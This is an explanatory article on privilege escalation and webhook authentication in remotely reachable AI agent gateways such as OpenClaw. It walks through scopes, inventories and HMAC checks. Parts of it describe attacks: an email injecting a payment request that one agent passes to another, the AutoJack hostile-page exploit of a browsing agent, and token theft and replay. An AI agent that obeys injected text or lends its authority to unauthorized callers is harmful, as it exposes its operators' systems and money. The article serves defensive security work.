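# Privilege Escalation and Webhook Authentication in Remotely Reachable AI Agents

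## How remote agents take commands, and what authentication settles

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model act as well as write. The program sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a shell (the program through which a computer takes typed commands). The model answers with text or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of the tools with given arguments. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. In Anthropic's agent software, for example, each response from the Claude model can contain text and tool calls, every tool result goes back to Claude as a new message, and the loop ends when a response contains only text.

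People often want to reach an agent from another device, such as a phone, or have another service start it when an event occurs. For this the agent needs a gateway, a server process that receives remote commands, checks them and passes them to an agent or a tool. Some commands come from an operator, a person or program allowed to control the agent through its gateway. Others come as webhooks, HTTP requests that one service sends to another to report an event. Anyone who gets a command past the gateway may be able to run programs on the host, so the host's security depends heavily on how the gateway identifies callers and decides what access to give them.

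OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform first released in November 2025, is unusually well documented, partly because outsiders have found so many flaws in it. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 security advisories in eleven weeks. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, one long-running gateway per host maintains the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other chat services, and also accepts connections from OpenClaw's own apps, its command-line client and automations. By default, only programs on the same computer can connect to the gateway. An owner who wants remote access has to open a route, preferably through a private network. Chat messages can arrive without such a route because the gateway can fetch them from the chat service.

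### From the network to the tool call

Suppose a small software company has one gateway and one main agent, which can read the company's code, edit files, run shell commands and post to chat. An administrator manages the gateway, a developer uses the agent every day, and a contractor works on one part of the product and should see only their own work. The company's code-hosting service sends a webhook whenever someone proposes a change, so that an agent can review it, and a monitoring service sends one when the website goes down.

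The developer, working from home, asks the agent to run the tests on a branch and report what failed. The developer's laptop opens a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries messages in both directions. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol handshake*, the gateway first sends a challenge containing a nonce, a value meant for one use. The laptop replies with its credential, the role and permissions it wants, its public key, and a signature that covers the nonce. The signature shows that the laptop holds the matching private key, and the fresh nonce prevents anyone who recorded an earlier connection from replaying it. A device that the gateway has never seen must normally go through pairing first, an approval step in which the gateway accepts the device and records its permissions.

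The gateway then reports which scopes are in force. A scope is a named permission attached to a credential or connection. In OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, `operator.read` covers status, logs and stored conversations, `operator.write` adds sending messages and invoking tools, and `operator.admin` includes every other scope and allows configuration changes. At this point the laptop has established its identity and scopes but has not yet sent a request.

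Its first real request calls a method named `agent`. OpenClaw assigns each method a minimum scope, which for some methods depends on the contents of the request. An ordinary message sent through `agent` needs write scope, but the command `/reset` sent through the same method needs admin. The gateway determines the required scope before any other code handles the request, and, according to OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, it refuses any method without an assigned scope. The developer has write scope, so the request goes through.

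Next the gateway chooses a session, a stored conversation whose history the agent carries from one run to the next. A run is one episode in which an agent receives an instruction, reasons and calls tools. The request includes a key that identifies the session. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this key as "a routing selector, not an authorization token". The key determines which history the agent loads, but knowing it should not give anyone the right to read that history. The gateway returns an identifier for the run before the model starts working.

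OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the remaining steps. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, context files and the conversation, and sends it to the model. The model responds with a tool call, here a shell command that starts the tests. The software checks the arguments against the tool's schema, but a command to delete a directory fits the schema as well as one to list its contents. Limits on what commands can do therefore have to come from a tool policy, an approval step or a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and programs a tool can reach. Suwansathit and colleagues describe how, outside a sandbox, the command runs in the host's shell with full access to the host's files and processes. The output returns to the model, which may call more tools before it writes its reply, and the gateway saves the exchange.

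The command also leaves a log entry. OpenClaw's *Audit history* describes a ledger that by default records the start and finish of each run and each tool action, but never stores prompts, tool arguments or results. An administrator can learn that a run used the shell at a certain time, but has to open the session to find the command. An entry does not show that anyone authorized the action. A full queue or a crash can also lose records, so an action may have happened even if the ledger has no entry for it.

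With a webhook, the code-hosting service has no device to pair and keeps no connection open. In OpenClaw's *Inbound webhooks*, the caller sends a single HTTP request with a special hook token in a header. One endpoint places a short notice in the agent's main session. Another starts a run, by default in a fresh session. Once the gateway admits the run, it returns status code 200 and a run identifier. The run may still fail, and an administrator can search the logs for the identifier to learn how it ended. The process involves no challenge or list of scopes, so anyone who holds the token can start a run.

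### A known caller with a forbidden request

Authentication establishes who sent a request, and authorization decides whether that sender may do what the request asks. When the developer types `/config set` into the chat window, authentication succeeds because the connection is genuine and the laptop's signature is valid. That doesn't settle whether the developer may run the command. The method that carries chat messages, `chat.send`, requires only write access, which the developer has. But this message would change the gateway's configuration, which OpenClaw allows only administrators to do. The gateway therefore has to check authorization again after it reads the message and finds the command.

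Without such a second check, a caller with a valid identity can gain authority that nobody granted, which is called privilege escalation. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) records a case in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.24, where a caller with write scope could use `chat.send` to change the lists of people allowed to message the agent, a change meant for administrators. The contractor would also be escalating by opening the developer's session, even without gaining administrator powers.

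PraisonAI, another agent framework, makes the difference visible to the caller. An administrator can give each operator a separate token with its own scopes. According to PraisonAI's *Gateway operator scopes*, a caller with a valid token but too little permission receives HTTP status 403, the words "insufficient scope" and the name of the missing scope. By convention, a caller with an invalid credential receives 401, as happens with a wrong hook token in OpenClaw. Someone testing a gateway can use the two codes to tell which check refused a request.

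What authentication proves about a caller depends on the credential. A login verified by a trusted proxy can identify a person. A device key identifies a laptop but not the person using it. A shared secret, which is a password or token known to several parties, shows only that the caller is one of them. OpenClaw treats anyone with the gateway's shared secret as a trusted operator, and several of its HTTP endpoints give that caller the full default set of scopes even if the caller asked for fewer. PraisonAI likewise grants every scope to every authenticated client until an administrator writes a policy. These defaults are reasonable for one person with one agent, but at the company with five callers they would let every authenticated caller pass every authorization check.

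Even a strong credential proves only who sent a message. The code-hosting service can prove that it sent the webhook, but someone else, possibly a stranger, wrote the proposed change and its description. This matters more for AI agents than for most software.

### What changes when a message can reach any tool

In an ordinary web service, each endpoint performs a fixed action, such as canceling an order, so an administrator who grants access to it knows roughly what they have granted. Suwansathit and colleagues write that code determines behavior in a traditional application, whereas in an agent framework "the model's output is itself a control signal". A single endpoint for sending messages can give access to any tool the agent has. If one of those tools is a shell, permission to send a message may amount to permission to run commands.

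OpenClaw openly accepts that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority over them. In the default setup for a single operator, the agent runs commands on the host without asking for approval. By OpenClaw's account, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." A caller with write scope can also invoke a tool more directly by naming it in a call to `tools.invoke`, and the gateway runs it, subject to its tool policy. Even with this method, OpenClaw reserves a few tools for administrators.

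A model will sometimes refuse an improper request, but its refusal is not a reliable safeguard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* observes that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. PraisonAI offers a firmer control by using one scope for sending messages and another for approving the resulting tool calls, so the person who requests a command need not be the person who approves it. This separation helps only with tools that require approval, and PraisonAI warns that granting the approvals scope is effectively granting remote command execution.

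Security engineers have long called a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning one that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, a compiler at a timesharing company. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler had authority from both the user and its own permissions, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using.

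*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security (2026)* applies the idea to agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. A confused deputy failure occurs when an authenticated user starts a task that touches some resource, (user, resource) is not in R, (agent, resource) is in R, and the agent goes ahead. In the paper's example, a correctly authenticated employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent answers because it is allowed to read the personnel database, even though the employee is not.

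An agent that acts with the user's permissions instead of its own would handle the salary request correctly, but this remedy is harder to apply when one agent passes work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents (2026)* follows a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate its caller, but it cannot detect that the request came from the text of an email. This is worse than the case of Hardy's compiler, which followed fixed rules and received its bad instruction from the user who ran it. Here a probabilistic model makes the decision, and the instruction can come from a document that the user only wanted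 read.

In Hardy's account, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler permission to write in its home directory. An administrator who adds a tool to an agent does much the same thing. Everyone who could already message the agent can now try to use the new tool, although no one has changed any user's permissions.

### The example deployment

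The company can now write down what it wants from each caller, before asking whether any product can enforce it.

| Caller | Reaches the gateway by | Should be able to | Should not be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Paired laptop | Change the configuration, approve devices, read all sessions and logs | Lend the administrator credential to a person or service |
| Developer | Paired laptop | Start and stop runs, edit code and run commands in the project, read the team's shared sessions | Change the configuration, approve devices, alter who may message the agent |
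| Contractor | Paired laptop | Start runs in a sandbox, read their own sessions and results | Read other people's sessions or the gateway's logs, run commands on the host |
| Code-hosting webhook | HTTP request | Start a review of the proposed change, which reads the code and posts comments | Edit or merge code, run commands on the host, choose another agent or session |
| Monitoring webhook | HTTP request | Report an outage and have an agent notify the person on call | Restart services, read code, change the configuration |

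The contractor's row is the most awkward of the human ones. In OpenClaw, even plain read scope opens logs and diagnostics for the whole gateway, and write scope allows tool calls across it. OpenClaw also has narrower scopes that cover a person's own sessions, and named roles that can hide everyone else's sessions and force new sessions into a sandbox. Its maintainers present these roles as a way to organize people who already trust each other, so it is unclear whether a contractor belongs on the company's gateway at all.

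For the two webhooks, the limits have to be set on the agent that each one starts. A request with a valid hook token starts a run that can use any tool its agent has, so the reviewing agent should not be able to merge code. An outage report sent to the monitoring webhook may quote an error message, part of which may have come from a website visitor. OpenClaw treats text sent to its notification endpoint as trusted, and advises operators to route outside content to an agent with restricted tools. In its standard setup, both services also use the same hook token, so an intruder who steals it from the monitoring service can request code reviews too, and the gateway will authenticate those requests correctly under its own rules.

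## Setting the trust boundary and listing every way in

The contractor belongs on the company's gateway only if everyone who uses it trusts one another, because OpenClaw can enforce very little between people on the same gateway. It supports one trust boundary per gateway, which means either a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. People who might attack each other need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. Scopes and roles still apply inside a gateway, but OpenClaw describes the roles as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". A tenant is a customer or group whose data the others must not reach.

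By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read, search and message every session on the gateway, including other people's. A sandboxed agent can reach only its own session and those it started, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcripts. The gateway also keeps transcripts as ordinary files on the host, so OpenClaw warns that any program with access to the disk can read them. Anyone who can edit the configuration files counts as a trusted operator. If the contractor can get an unsandboxed agent to run shell commands under the gateway's account, the contractor can read the developer's sessions and perhaps rewrite the rules meant to prevent it.

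The trust model also determines what OpenClaw will fix. Its maintainers have published advisories for bugs that let callers exceed their scopes, but they normally close a report without a patch if it assumes hostile users share a gateway or shows only that an operator can read a colleague's session.

### Named roles or separate gateways

Separate gateways take more money and work to run. Each has its own state, credentials and network connections, so someone has to patch it, replace its secrets and connect its chat accounts. People on different gateways also can't share sessions, in which OpenClaw records each conversation's creator, owner and participants. OpenClaw's `fleet` command reduces the work by creating one locked-down container per tenant, but it is still experimental. Containers on one machine normally share its operating-system kernel. For stronger isolation, OpenClaw points to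 gVisor, which puts a second kernel layer between the container and the host, then to Kata, which gives each container a lightweight virtual machine, and finally to separate computers.

Named roles add much less overhead. A role can hide other people's sessions, limit which agents a person may use, and set a ceiling on the scopes that person can hold. These limits apply only once the administrator configures roles. After that, anyone without a valid assignment gets the default role, which OpenClaw recommends setting to deny everything in a hardened deployment.

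The contractor's role would also depend on the sandbox, which has a mixed record. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 39 advisories at OpenClaw's container boundary by mid-April 2026, two critical and 14 high-severity. They found that OpenClaw had relied on the container software's configuration for isolation instead of enforcing isolation itself. Developers have since patched specific flaws, but confining the contractor on a shared gateway still requires the role, the session rules and the sandbox all to work. On a separate machine with separate credentials, a failure in any of them exposes only the contractor's own project.

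A useful way to choose is to imagine that the person, or someone who steals their laptop, deliberately tries to get around the role. The developer can already run commands on the host, so the company is trusting the developer whatever the role allows, and the role mainly prevents accidents. The company has no such reason to trust the contractor, who needs only one part of the code, so it gives the contractor a separate gateway on a small virtual machine, with a copy of that code and credentials that work nowhere else. If the contractor already had a login on the main server and access to all the code, a second gateway would add little.

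The administrator and the developer both stay on the main gateway. Under OpenClaw's guidance, a company-wide agent is acceptable when everyone using it belongs to the same trust boundary and the agent does only company work. The guidance recommends running the agent on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own operating-system user and browser profile, and no personal accounts signed in.

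Strangers who never log in to this gateway can affect it too, because anyone who proposes a code change can put text in front of the reviewing agent. Under the default settings, that agent could search the administrator's sessions if it ran outside a sandbox. The company runs it in a sandbox, restricts its session tools to its own session and turns off messaging between agents. If the agent needed wider access to do its job, it too would belong on a separate gateway.

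### Taking the inventory

The company can enforce its boundary only at the entrances it knows about. An inventory records who can reach each entrance, which credential it accepts, and the most powerful action that the tools behind it permit, even if the entrance exists for something harmless. The monitoring webhook exists to report outages, but if the agent behind it has a shell, its entry should list running commands.

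The administrator first lists every port on which a program on the host accepts connections, along with the network address it listens on. This can reveal forgotten services. The administrator then checks the gateway's configuration for entrances that need no open port, such as chat accounts from which the gateway fetches messages.

Control connections and HTTP endpoints need separate entries in the list, even when they share a port, because they can take different credentials. In OpenClaw, a laptop on a control connection presents a device key, while several HTTP endpoints accept the gateway's shared secret. Webhooks need their own entries for the same reason. Plugins can add routes (web addresses) to the gateway. The administrator should send each one a request without a credential to see whether the gateway's authentication covers it.

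For a chat channel, the administrator needs to know who can trigger the agent and whose words the model will read. An allowlist in OpenClaw controls who can trigger the agent, but by default the model also receives quoted replies and thread history from people not on the list. The `contextVisibility` setting can filter out these messages.

Paired devices can receive commands as well as send them. An administrator can pair a Mac as a node, which is a device on which the gateway can run commands. OpenClaw describes the result as remote code execution on that Mac. Pairing approves the device once, but individual commands still depend on the gateway's command policy and the Mac's own approval settings.

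A scheduled job has no caller when it starts, so its entry should name everyone who can create or edit the job and any outside text it reads.

The last kind of entrance is the tool server, a program that offers tools to agents. Tool servers often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced by Anthropic. A local MCP server runs as a child process of the agent's software, while a remote one accepts connections over a network. Anyone who can connect directly to a tool server can bypass the gateway and all its scopes, so the server needs its own authentication.

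OpenClaw's `openclaw security audit` command automates part of this work. It checks for exposed network addresses, short tokens, chat groups open to strangers, loose file permissions and plugins that load without an allowlist. According to its documentation, operators should deal first with anything that is both open and connected to tools, then with public network exposure. The command can't detect that someone on an allowlist has left the company. The ten attack surfaces that Suwansathit and colleagues define make a good second checklist, because they include the model provider and messages between agents, which a list of open ports would miss.

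Suppose the company's administrator finds four things missing from the original list of callers: a plugin that shows build results, a Mac that builds the phone app, a nightly job that updates software libraries, and a tool server for customer support tickets. The contractor has not yet moved to the new gateway. The inventory of the main gateway and the services around it might look like this.

| Way in | Who can reach it | Credential | Most powerful action behind it |
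|---|---|---|---|
| Control connection | Staff on the private network | Device key with approved scopes | Change the configuration, run commands on the host |
| HTTP endpoints | Any device on the private network | Gateway's shared secret | Run tools with the full default scopes |
| Webhook endpoint | Anyone on the internet | One hook token, held by two services | Start a run with all the tools of the chosen agent |
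| Build-results plugin | Any device on the private network | None | Read build logs and restart a build |
| Team chat channel | Everyone in the channel, including the contractor | Chat account on the allowlist | Run commands through the main agent |
| Build Mac | Operators and agents with access to its commands | Node's pairing token | Run commands on the Mac, sign the phone app |
| Nightly library update | Anyone who can edit the schedule; authors of the release notes it reads | None when it starts | Edit code and run commands |
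| Ticket server | Any device on the office network | Fixed API key | Read and change customer tickets |

The company's main decision was to move the contractor to a separate gateway. This achieves little while the contractor can still use the team channel, listed in the chat row, to ask the main agent to run commands. The administrator has to either remove the contractor from the allowlist and filter the contractor's quoted messages, or move the agent to a channel without the contractor.

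The webhook has the widest reach and a single shared credential, so it needs better authentication and an agent with fewer tools. The nightly job also needs fewer tools, since strangers write some of what it reads. Some entry points can be removed. For example, if nobody uses the build-results page, removing the plugin is safer than adding a login to it.

### Why listening only on the local machine is not enough

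It is worth having the gateway listen only on loopback, the network address a computer uses to reach itself, because this blocks direct connections from other machines. OpenClaw's hardened baseline combines this setting with a long random token. But every program on the host can still connect to the gateway, so local programs belong in the inventory. Some of them, especially web browsers, run code written by strangers.

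*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-25253. Versions of OpenClaw before 2026.1.29 accepted a gateway address from a link, opened a WebSocket to it without asking the user, and sent the user's authentication token over it. An attacker only had to persuade someone to click the link to get the token, and could then take full control of that person's OpenClaw and run code on the machine. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the flaw as cross-site WebSocket hijacking, in which a hostile web page misuses the visitor's browser to open a connection, and rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. Restricting incoming connections could not have protected the token, because the user's own computer opened the connection that leaked it.

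An agent that browses the web can open a hostile page without a person clicking a link. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated this with AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio. Developers run AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface for Microsoft Research's multi-agent framework AutoGen, on their own machines. In the demonstration, a browsing agent on the same machine opened a hostile page to summarize it. A script on the page connected to AutoGen Studio over loopback and started a program under the developer's account.

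The attack combined three weaknesses. AutoGen Studio accepted WebSocket connections whose stated origin was the local machine. This check is meant to stop a page in a person's browser, but Microsoft found that a page loaded by the local agent could get past it. AutoGen Studio's login check also skipped the route for MCP connections, which was supposed to do its own checking but did not, so the route stayed open whichever login method an administrator turned on. Finally, the route let the caller name the program to start and had no list of permitted programs.

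The maintainers have since put the route behind the normal login and stopped taking the program's name from the connection address. The vulnerable code never appeared in a published package, so it exposed only developers who built AutoGen Studio from source during a limited period. AutoJack is good evidence that the method works, but Microsoft reports no real victims, so the case doesn't indicate how often attackers use it.

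Microsoft advises requiring authentication even on local services, and running the browsing agent under a different operating-system user or in a container or virtual machine. The inventory entry for a loopback service should name every program on the machine, including any browser an agent controls.

Many administrators put a reverse proxy, a server that forwards outside requests, on the same host as the gateway. Every forwarded request then arrives from loopback and can look local, even if it began elsewhere. OpenClaw therefore checks for the headers that proxies add. If these headers come from an address that the administrator has not listed as a trusted proxy, the gateway does not treat the connection as local, and it rejects the connection if authentication is off. The proxy must overwrite any forwarding headers that callers supply, because callers can forge them.

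OpenClaw also lets a backend program that connects directly over loopback use internal control methods with only the gateway's shared secret, without a device key. An intruder who has access to the host and finds the secret can therefore skip pairing.

### Where researchers have found flaws

Suwansathit and colleagues offer the best survey of OpenClaw's weak points. They sorted the 470 advisories filed between January 31 and April 15, 2026, by the part of the system where each flaw occurs and by the attacker's technique. The gateway's WebSocket interface had the most advisories, 121 (25.7%), including seven critical and 47 of high severity. Channel input, where chat messages and webhooks enter, had 119 (25.3%). The code that decides which shell commands may run had 77, and the interface between the agent's decisions and its tools had 69.

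About half the advisories concern the two places where outside commands arrive. The paper attributes this to a design in which each component makes its own trust decisions. OpenClaw's 15 chat adapters, for instance, each implemented their own sender checks and webhook verification, so the same mistakes recurred across them. This is a good reason to examine every entrance separately, even when one product supplies them all.

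The counts partly reflect where researchers looked. In the paper's February snapshot of 190 advisories, shell-command policy had the most, with 46, and the gateway had 40. By April the gateway had gained 81 more and shell-command policy 31. The first wave came from a coordinated audit, and more researchers joined as the project's disclosure process matured. An area with few advisories may be sound, or it may have had little scrutiny. The paper's detailed analysis of causes uses the smaller February counts for the gateway and the chat channels, including ten webhook authentication failures, so it does not explain most of the later advisories. The corpus also provides little evidence about how well roles separate hostile users, because OpenClaw does not promise that separation.

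Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, started from users' complaints. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 OpenClaw-related Reddit forums, used two language models to pick out 1,218 candidates, and kept 162 after reading them. They also kept 180 of 358 security-labeled issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository. Two people coded each item, with a third settling disagreements, and matched the problems to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalog of software weaknesses.

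The study identified 521 weakness instances of 59 types. Access control accounted for 184 (35.3%), followed by exposed sensitive data at 18.4% and injection at 16.7%. The access control category includes exposed gateways, weak authentication, permissive defaults and agents that exceeded their intended permissions. Some of these are configuration mistakes that would never receive an advisory, so the study is a useful complement to the other corpus.

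Akhond and colleagues counted a weakness instance when someone reported evidence of a problem. They did not confirm that an attacker could exploit it, and one post could contribute several instances. The percentages describe public complaints, not the share of installations with a given fault. The filter may also have missed many relevant posts. A check of 200 rejected posts found no relevant ones, but a sample that small cannot rule out a miss rate of about 1.5%. Across some 24,000 rejected posts, that would mean more than 300 missed reports, roughly twice the number the study kept. Akhond and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds.

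The two studies count different things, and both cover only OpenClaw. Even so, they agree that access is the largest problem.

### How often deployed systems lack sound authentication

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines that index internet-connected machines to find 28,715 candidate servers. They sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found only one that was not a real MCP server.

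Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth, a protocol that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The risk is probably smaller than the first figure suggests, because most of the unauthenticated servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, addresses and phone numbers.

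The researchers tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The most common category of flaw, found on 96.6% of the servers, involved the automatic registration of new client programs with the login server. On some servers, an attacker could register a program with the attacker's own return address. If a victim then approved the login, the server would send the authorization code to the attacker.

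The 119 servers are under 5% of the 2,428 that used OAuth. The researchers could test only servers that supported automatic registration, and they had to leave out 316 with strict enterprise access controls, which may well have been better protected. The flaws also vary in seriousness. One type, a consent page that doesn't show the user where the authorization will go, helps an attacker only as part of a larger deception. The researchers confirmed each flaw by hand but did not carry attacks through to real users' data. Their results do not show that an outsider can break into every MCP server that uses OAuth.

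*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan by the security company Wiz of 3,074 internet-facing installations of LiteLLM, an open-source proxy that passes requests to AI model providers and can hold the keys for all of them. Of these installations, 9.6% either accepted the default master key or required no authentication. Before a patch, LiteLLM made every caller an administrator if its owner had configured no authentication. Wiz also found a flaw, now patched, that let an authenticated caller run code on the server with full system privileges. Combined with the missing authentication, this flaw let a stranger take control of the machine.

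A strong master key did not protect every LiteLLM server either. The MCP route checked tokens separately and let callers in even when their tokens failed the check. Wiz saw attackers exploit this flaw, CVE-2026-59822, against its decoy servers, and LiteLLM has since patched it. AutoGen Studio had made a similar mistake by protecting most of the product with a login but leaving a route for tools unprotected.

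These rates do not show how likely a given agent gateway is to be open. Both scans covered only servers visible from the internet, and some MCP servers may be public on purpose, whereas an administrator's key should never be public. For OpenClaw, Zheng and colleagues cite a March 2026 investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs, who found hundreds of administrative interfaces exposed online, leaking configuration files with API keys and other secrets. That count can't be converted to a rate because it comes without a total. An administrator can get a better answer for one deployment by trying every network entrance in the inventory without a credential, and then with any default key mentioned in the product's documentation.

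## Verifying that a webhook came from its claimed sender

Anyone on the internet can connect to the company's webhook endpoint and easily write a request that looks as if it came from the code-hosting service. *Webhook security*, by the webhook delivery vendor Svix, distinguishes three attacks. An attacker can invent an event (spoofing), alter a real one in transit (tampering), or capture a valid request and send it again later (replay).

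HTTPS encrypts the connection, which makes it hard to read or alter a request in transit. It does not stop spoofing, because in ordinary HTTPS only the receiving server has to prove its identity. It also protects a request only as far as the machine that decrypts it. Proxies, log files and debugging tools beyond that point may hold complete copies, and an attacker will probably look there for requests to replay.

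### Six ways to recognize a sender

The service that sends the webhook (the provider) decides which verification methods are available, so the receiver often has to use the best one offered.

| Method | What a valid request shows | What a leak costs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret URL | The caller knows the address | Anyone who sees the address can send any event | Harmless notifications, if the provider offers nothing better |
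| Source-address list | The connection came from the provider's network | Nothing, because the list is not secret | As an extra filter beside another method |
| Static bearer token | The caller holds the token | Anyone who sees one request can forge others | Between programs that one administrator controls |
| HMAC signature | Someone with the shared key signed these exact bytes | A thief who takes the key from either side can forge events | The usual choice for outside services |
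| Public-key signature | The holder of the private key signed these exact bytes | Nothing if the receiver's key leaks, but a stolen private key may endanger every customer | When the receiver should not be able to forge events |
| Mutual TLS | The machine at the other end holds the certificate's private key | A thief with that key can connect as the provider until the certificate expires or the receiver stops accepting it | When both sides can manage certificates |

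A secret URL can leak because servers routinely log request URLs. An early version of OpenClaw's *Webhooks* let callers put the hook token in the URL. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — hooks*, the gateway now refuses any request with a token in the URL, even if it also has a valid header.

ngrok's *Webhook Security in the Real World*, a survey by a company that connects private servers to the internet, recommends filtering by source address where a provider publishes its addresses, as GitHub does. The filter keeps out most strangers. But anyone can open an account with a large provider and point its webhooks at the company's gateway, and those requests will come from the right addresses too.

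A bearer token is a secret that the caller includes in every request. An HMAC signature is a short code that the provider computes from the message and a secret key, so the key itself never travels with the request. The receiver has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. With the SHA-256 hash function H, the calculation is

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m)),

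where K is the key padded to 64 bytes, m is the message, ipad and opad are fixed patterns, ⊕ combines bits by exclusive or, and ‖ joins two strings. The double hash has a purpose. If the provider simply hashed the key followed by the message, someone with one valid code could compute a valid code for a longer message without knowing the key.

Both sides hold the HMAC key, so a signature can't prove which of them wrote a message. A public-key signature can, because the receiver can check signatures but not make them. But the receiver must get the public key from a source it already trusts. ngrok reports that PayPal's requests include an address for the certificate, and a receiver that fetched a key from any address in the request would also accept an attacker's key. Turnkey's *Verify signatures* avoids this by having receivers fetch keys from a fixed address.

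Mutual TLS requires both machines to present certificates before they exchange any messages. It authenticates only the two ends of the encrypted connection, so if a proxy accepts the connection, the gateway has to rely on the proxy to verify the sender. ngrok considers managing certificates too much work for most uses.

### What OpenClaw's hook token leaves unproved

OpenClaw's own hook endpoint takes a static token in a header. According to OpenClaw, hook tokens "grant ingress access, not an authenticated sender identity." Two services at the company hold the same token, so the gateway can't tell which one sent a request. An administrator can route requests by a `source` field in the body, but the caller writes that field, so it doesn't verify the sender.

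The token also doesn't depend on the request's contents, so a proxy that has seen one outage report can reuse the token to send another with different text. Since the token carries no date, a captured request works until someone changes the token.

OpenClaw can detect a repeated request if the caller adds an idempotency key, a label that marks a retry as the same request. This prevents accidental duplicates but does little against an attacker, who can replace the key. The gateway discards each key five minutes after the run finishes, and a restart erases all of them.

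A verifying proxy can close most of these gaps without any change to OpenClaw. The provider sends its signed request to the proxy, which checks the signature, adds the hook token and forwards the event to the gateway. ngrok's *Webhook verification* describes a product that checks signatures, passes verified requests to the service behind it and answers all others with status 403. Wilson, in a guide for the webhook service Hookdeck, sets up the forwarding step for OpenClaw, including the token. OpenClaw advises operators to keep hook endpoints behind loopback, a private network or a trusted reverse proxy, and to expose only the path they need.

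At the company, each provider would then have its own signing secret, and only the proxy and the gateway would hold the hook token. The proxy should tie each secret to one path and one agent, so that a request signed with the monitoring service's secret can't start a code review. It should also discard any token or idempotency key the caller supplies and send the verified event identifier as the idempotency key.

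The signature check can't simply go into one of OpenClaw's transforms, the scripts that an administrator can run on incoming events. A transform receives the body after the gateway has parsed it, but the signature covers the original bytes. The proxy also doesn't protect against a program on the gateway's host that finds the hook token, because that program can call the endpoint directly.

Some agent platforms check signatures themselves. According to Nous Research's *Webhooks*, the company's Hermes agent will not start if any webhook route lacks a secret. An administrator can turn the check off for testing, but only while the gateway listens on loopback.

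### The HMAC check, in order

For years, providers each invented their own way to sign webhooks. Standard Webhooks is an open specification meant to replace these methods. Its steering committee includes people from Zapier, Twilio, ngrok and Svix. Willison (2023), in *8th December 2023*, noted the release of version 1.0.0 and called it "a loose specification". Standard Webhooks' *The Webhook Standard* lists OpenAI among the compatible senders, and Google uses the project's library in its example for receiving Gemini webhooks.

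A request that follows the specification has three extra headers: `webhook-id`, `webhook-timestamp` and `webhook-signature`. The timestamp counts seconds since the start of 1970. The provider joins the identifier, timestamp and body with dots, so an outage report might produce this string:

`evt_42.1796428800.{"status":"down"}`

The receiver should then work through seven steps.

1. Keep the raw bytes of the body, up to a size limit. Software that parses JSON and writes it out again may change the spacing or the order of fields, and then a genuine signature no longer matches. GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries* warns that a proxy or load balancer in front of the check can cause the same failure by modifying the payload or headers.

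2. Read the identifier, timestamp and signature from the headers, and refuse the request if any of them is missing. If the code runs the check only when it finds a signature, an attacker can get in by leaving the signature out.

3. Compute HMAC-SHA256 over the identifier, timestamp and body. The key is the secret without its `whsec_` prefix, decoded from base64, a way of writing bytes as text. If the signature covered only the body, an attacker could put a new identifier and time on an old request.

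4. Compare the result with the received signature in constant time, using a function that takes equally long wherever the two differ. An ordinary comparison may stop at the first wrong character, so its running time can reveal how much of a guess is right.

5. Check that the timestamp is close enough to the present. Without this step, a captured request stays valid for as long as the key does.

6. Look up the identifier among those already seen and refuse a repeat. Without this step, an attacker can replay a request as often as they like until its timestamp expires.

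7. Parse the body and act on it.

GitHub writes its signatures as 64 hexadecimal digits. If the fourth step uses an ordinary comparison, an attacker who could time it perfectly would need at most 16 guesses for each digit, or 1,024 in all, while blind guessing could take 2²⁵⁶. Network delays make such measurements difficult, but the safe function adds almost no overhead. GitHub advises developers never to use a plain `==` to compare signatures.

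A receiver can check the timestamp and the signature in either order and reject the same requests, provided the signature covers the timestamp. ngrok's procedure checks the timestamp first, while Svix's *What is timestamp tolerance?* puts the signature first. Checking the signature first makes errors easier to interpret, because a timestamp error on a correctly signed request means either a replay or, far more often according to Svix, a wrong clock on the receiving server.

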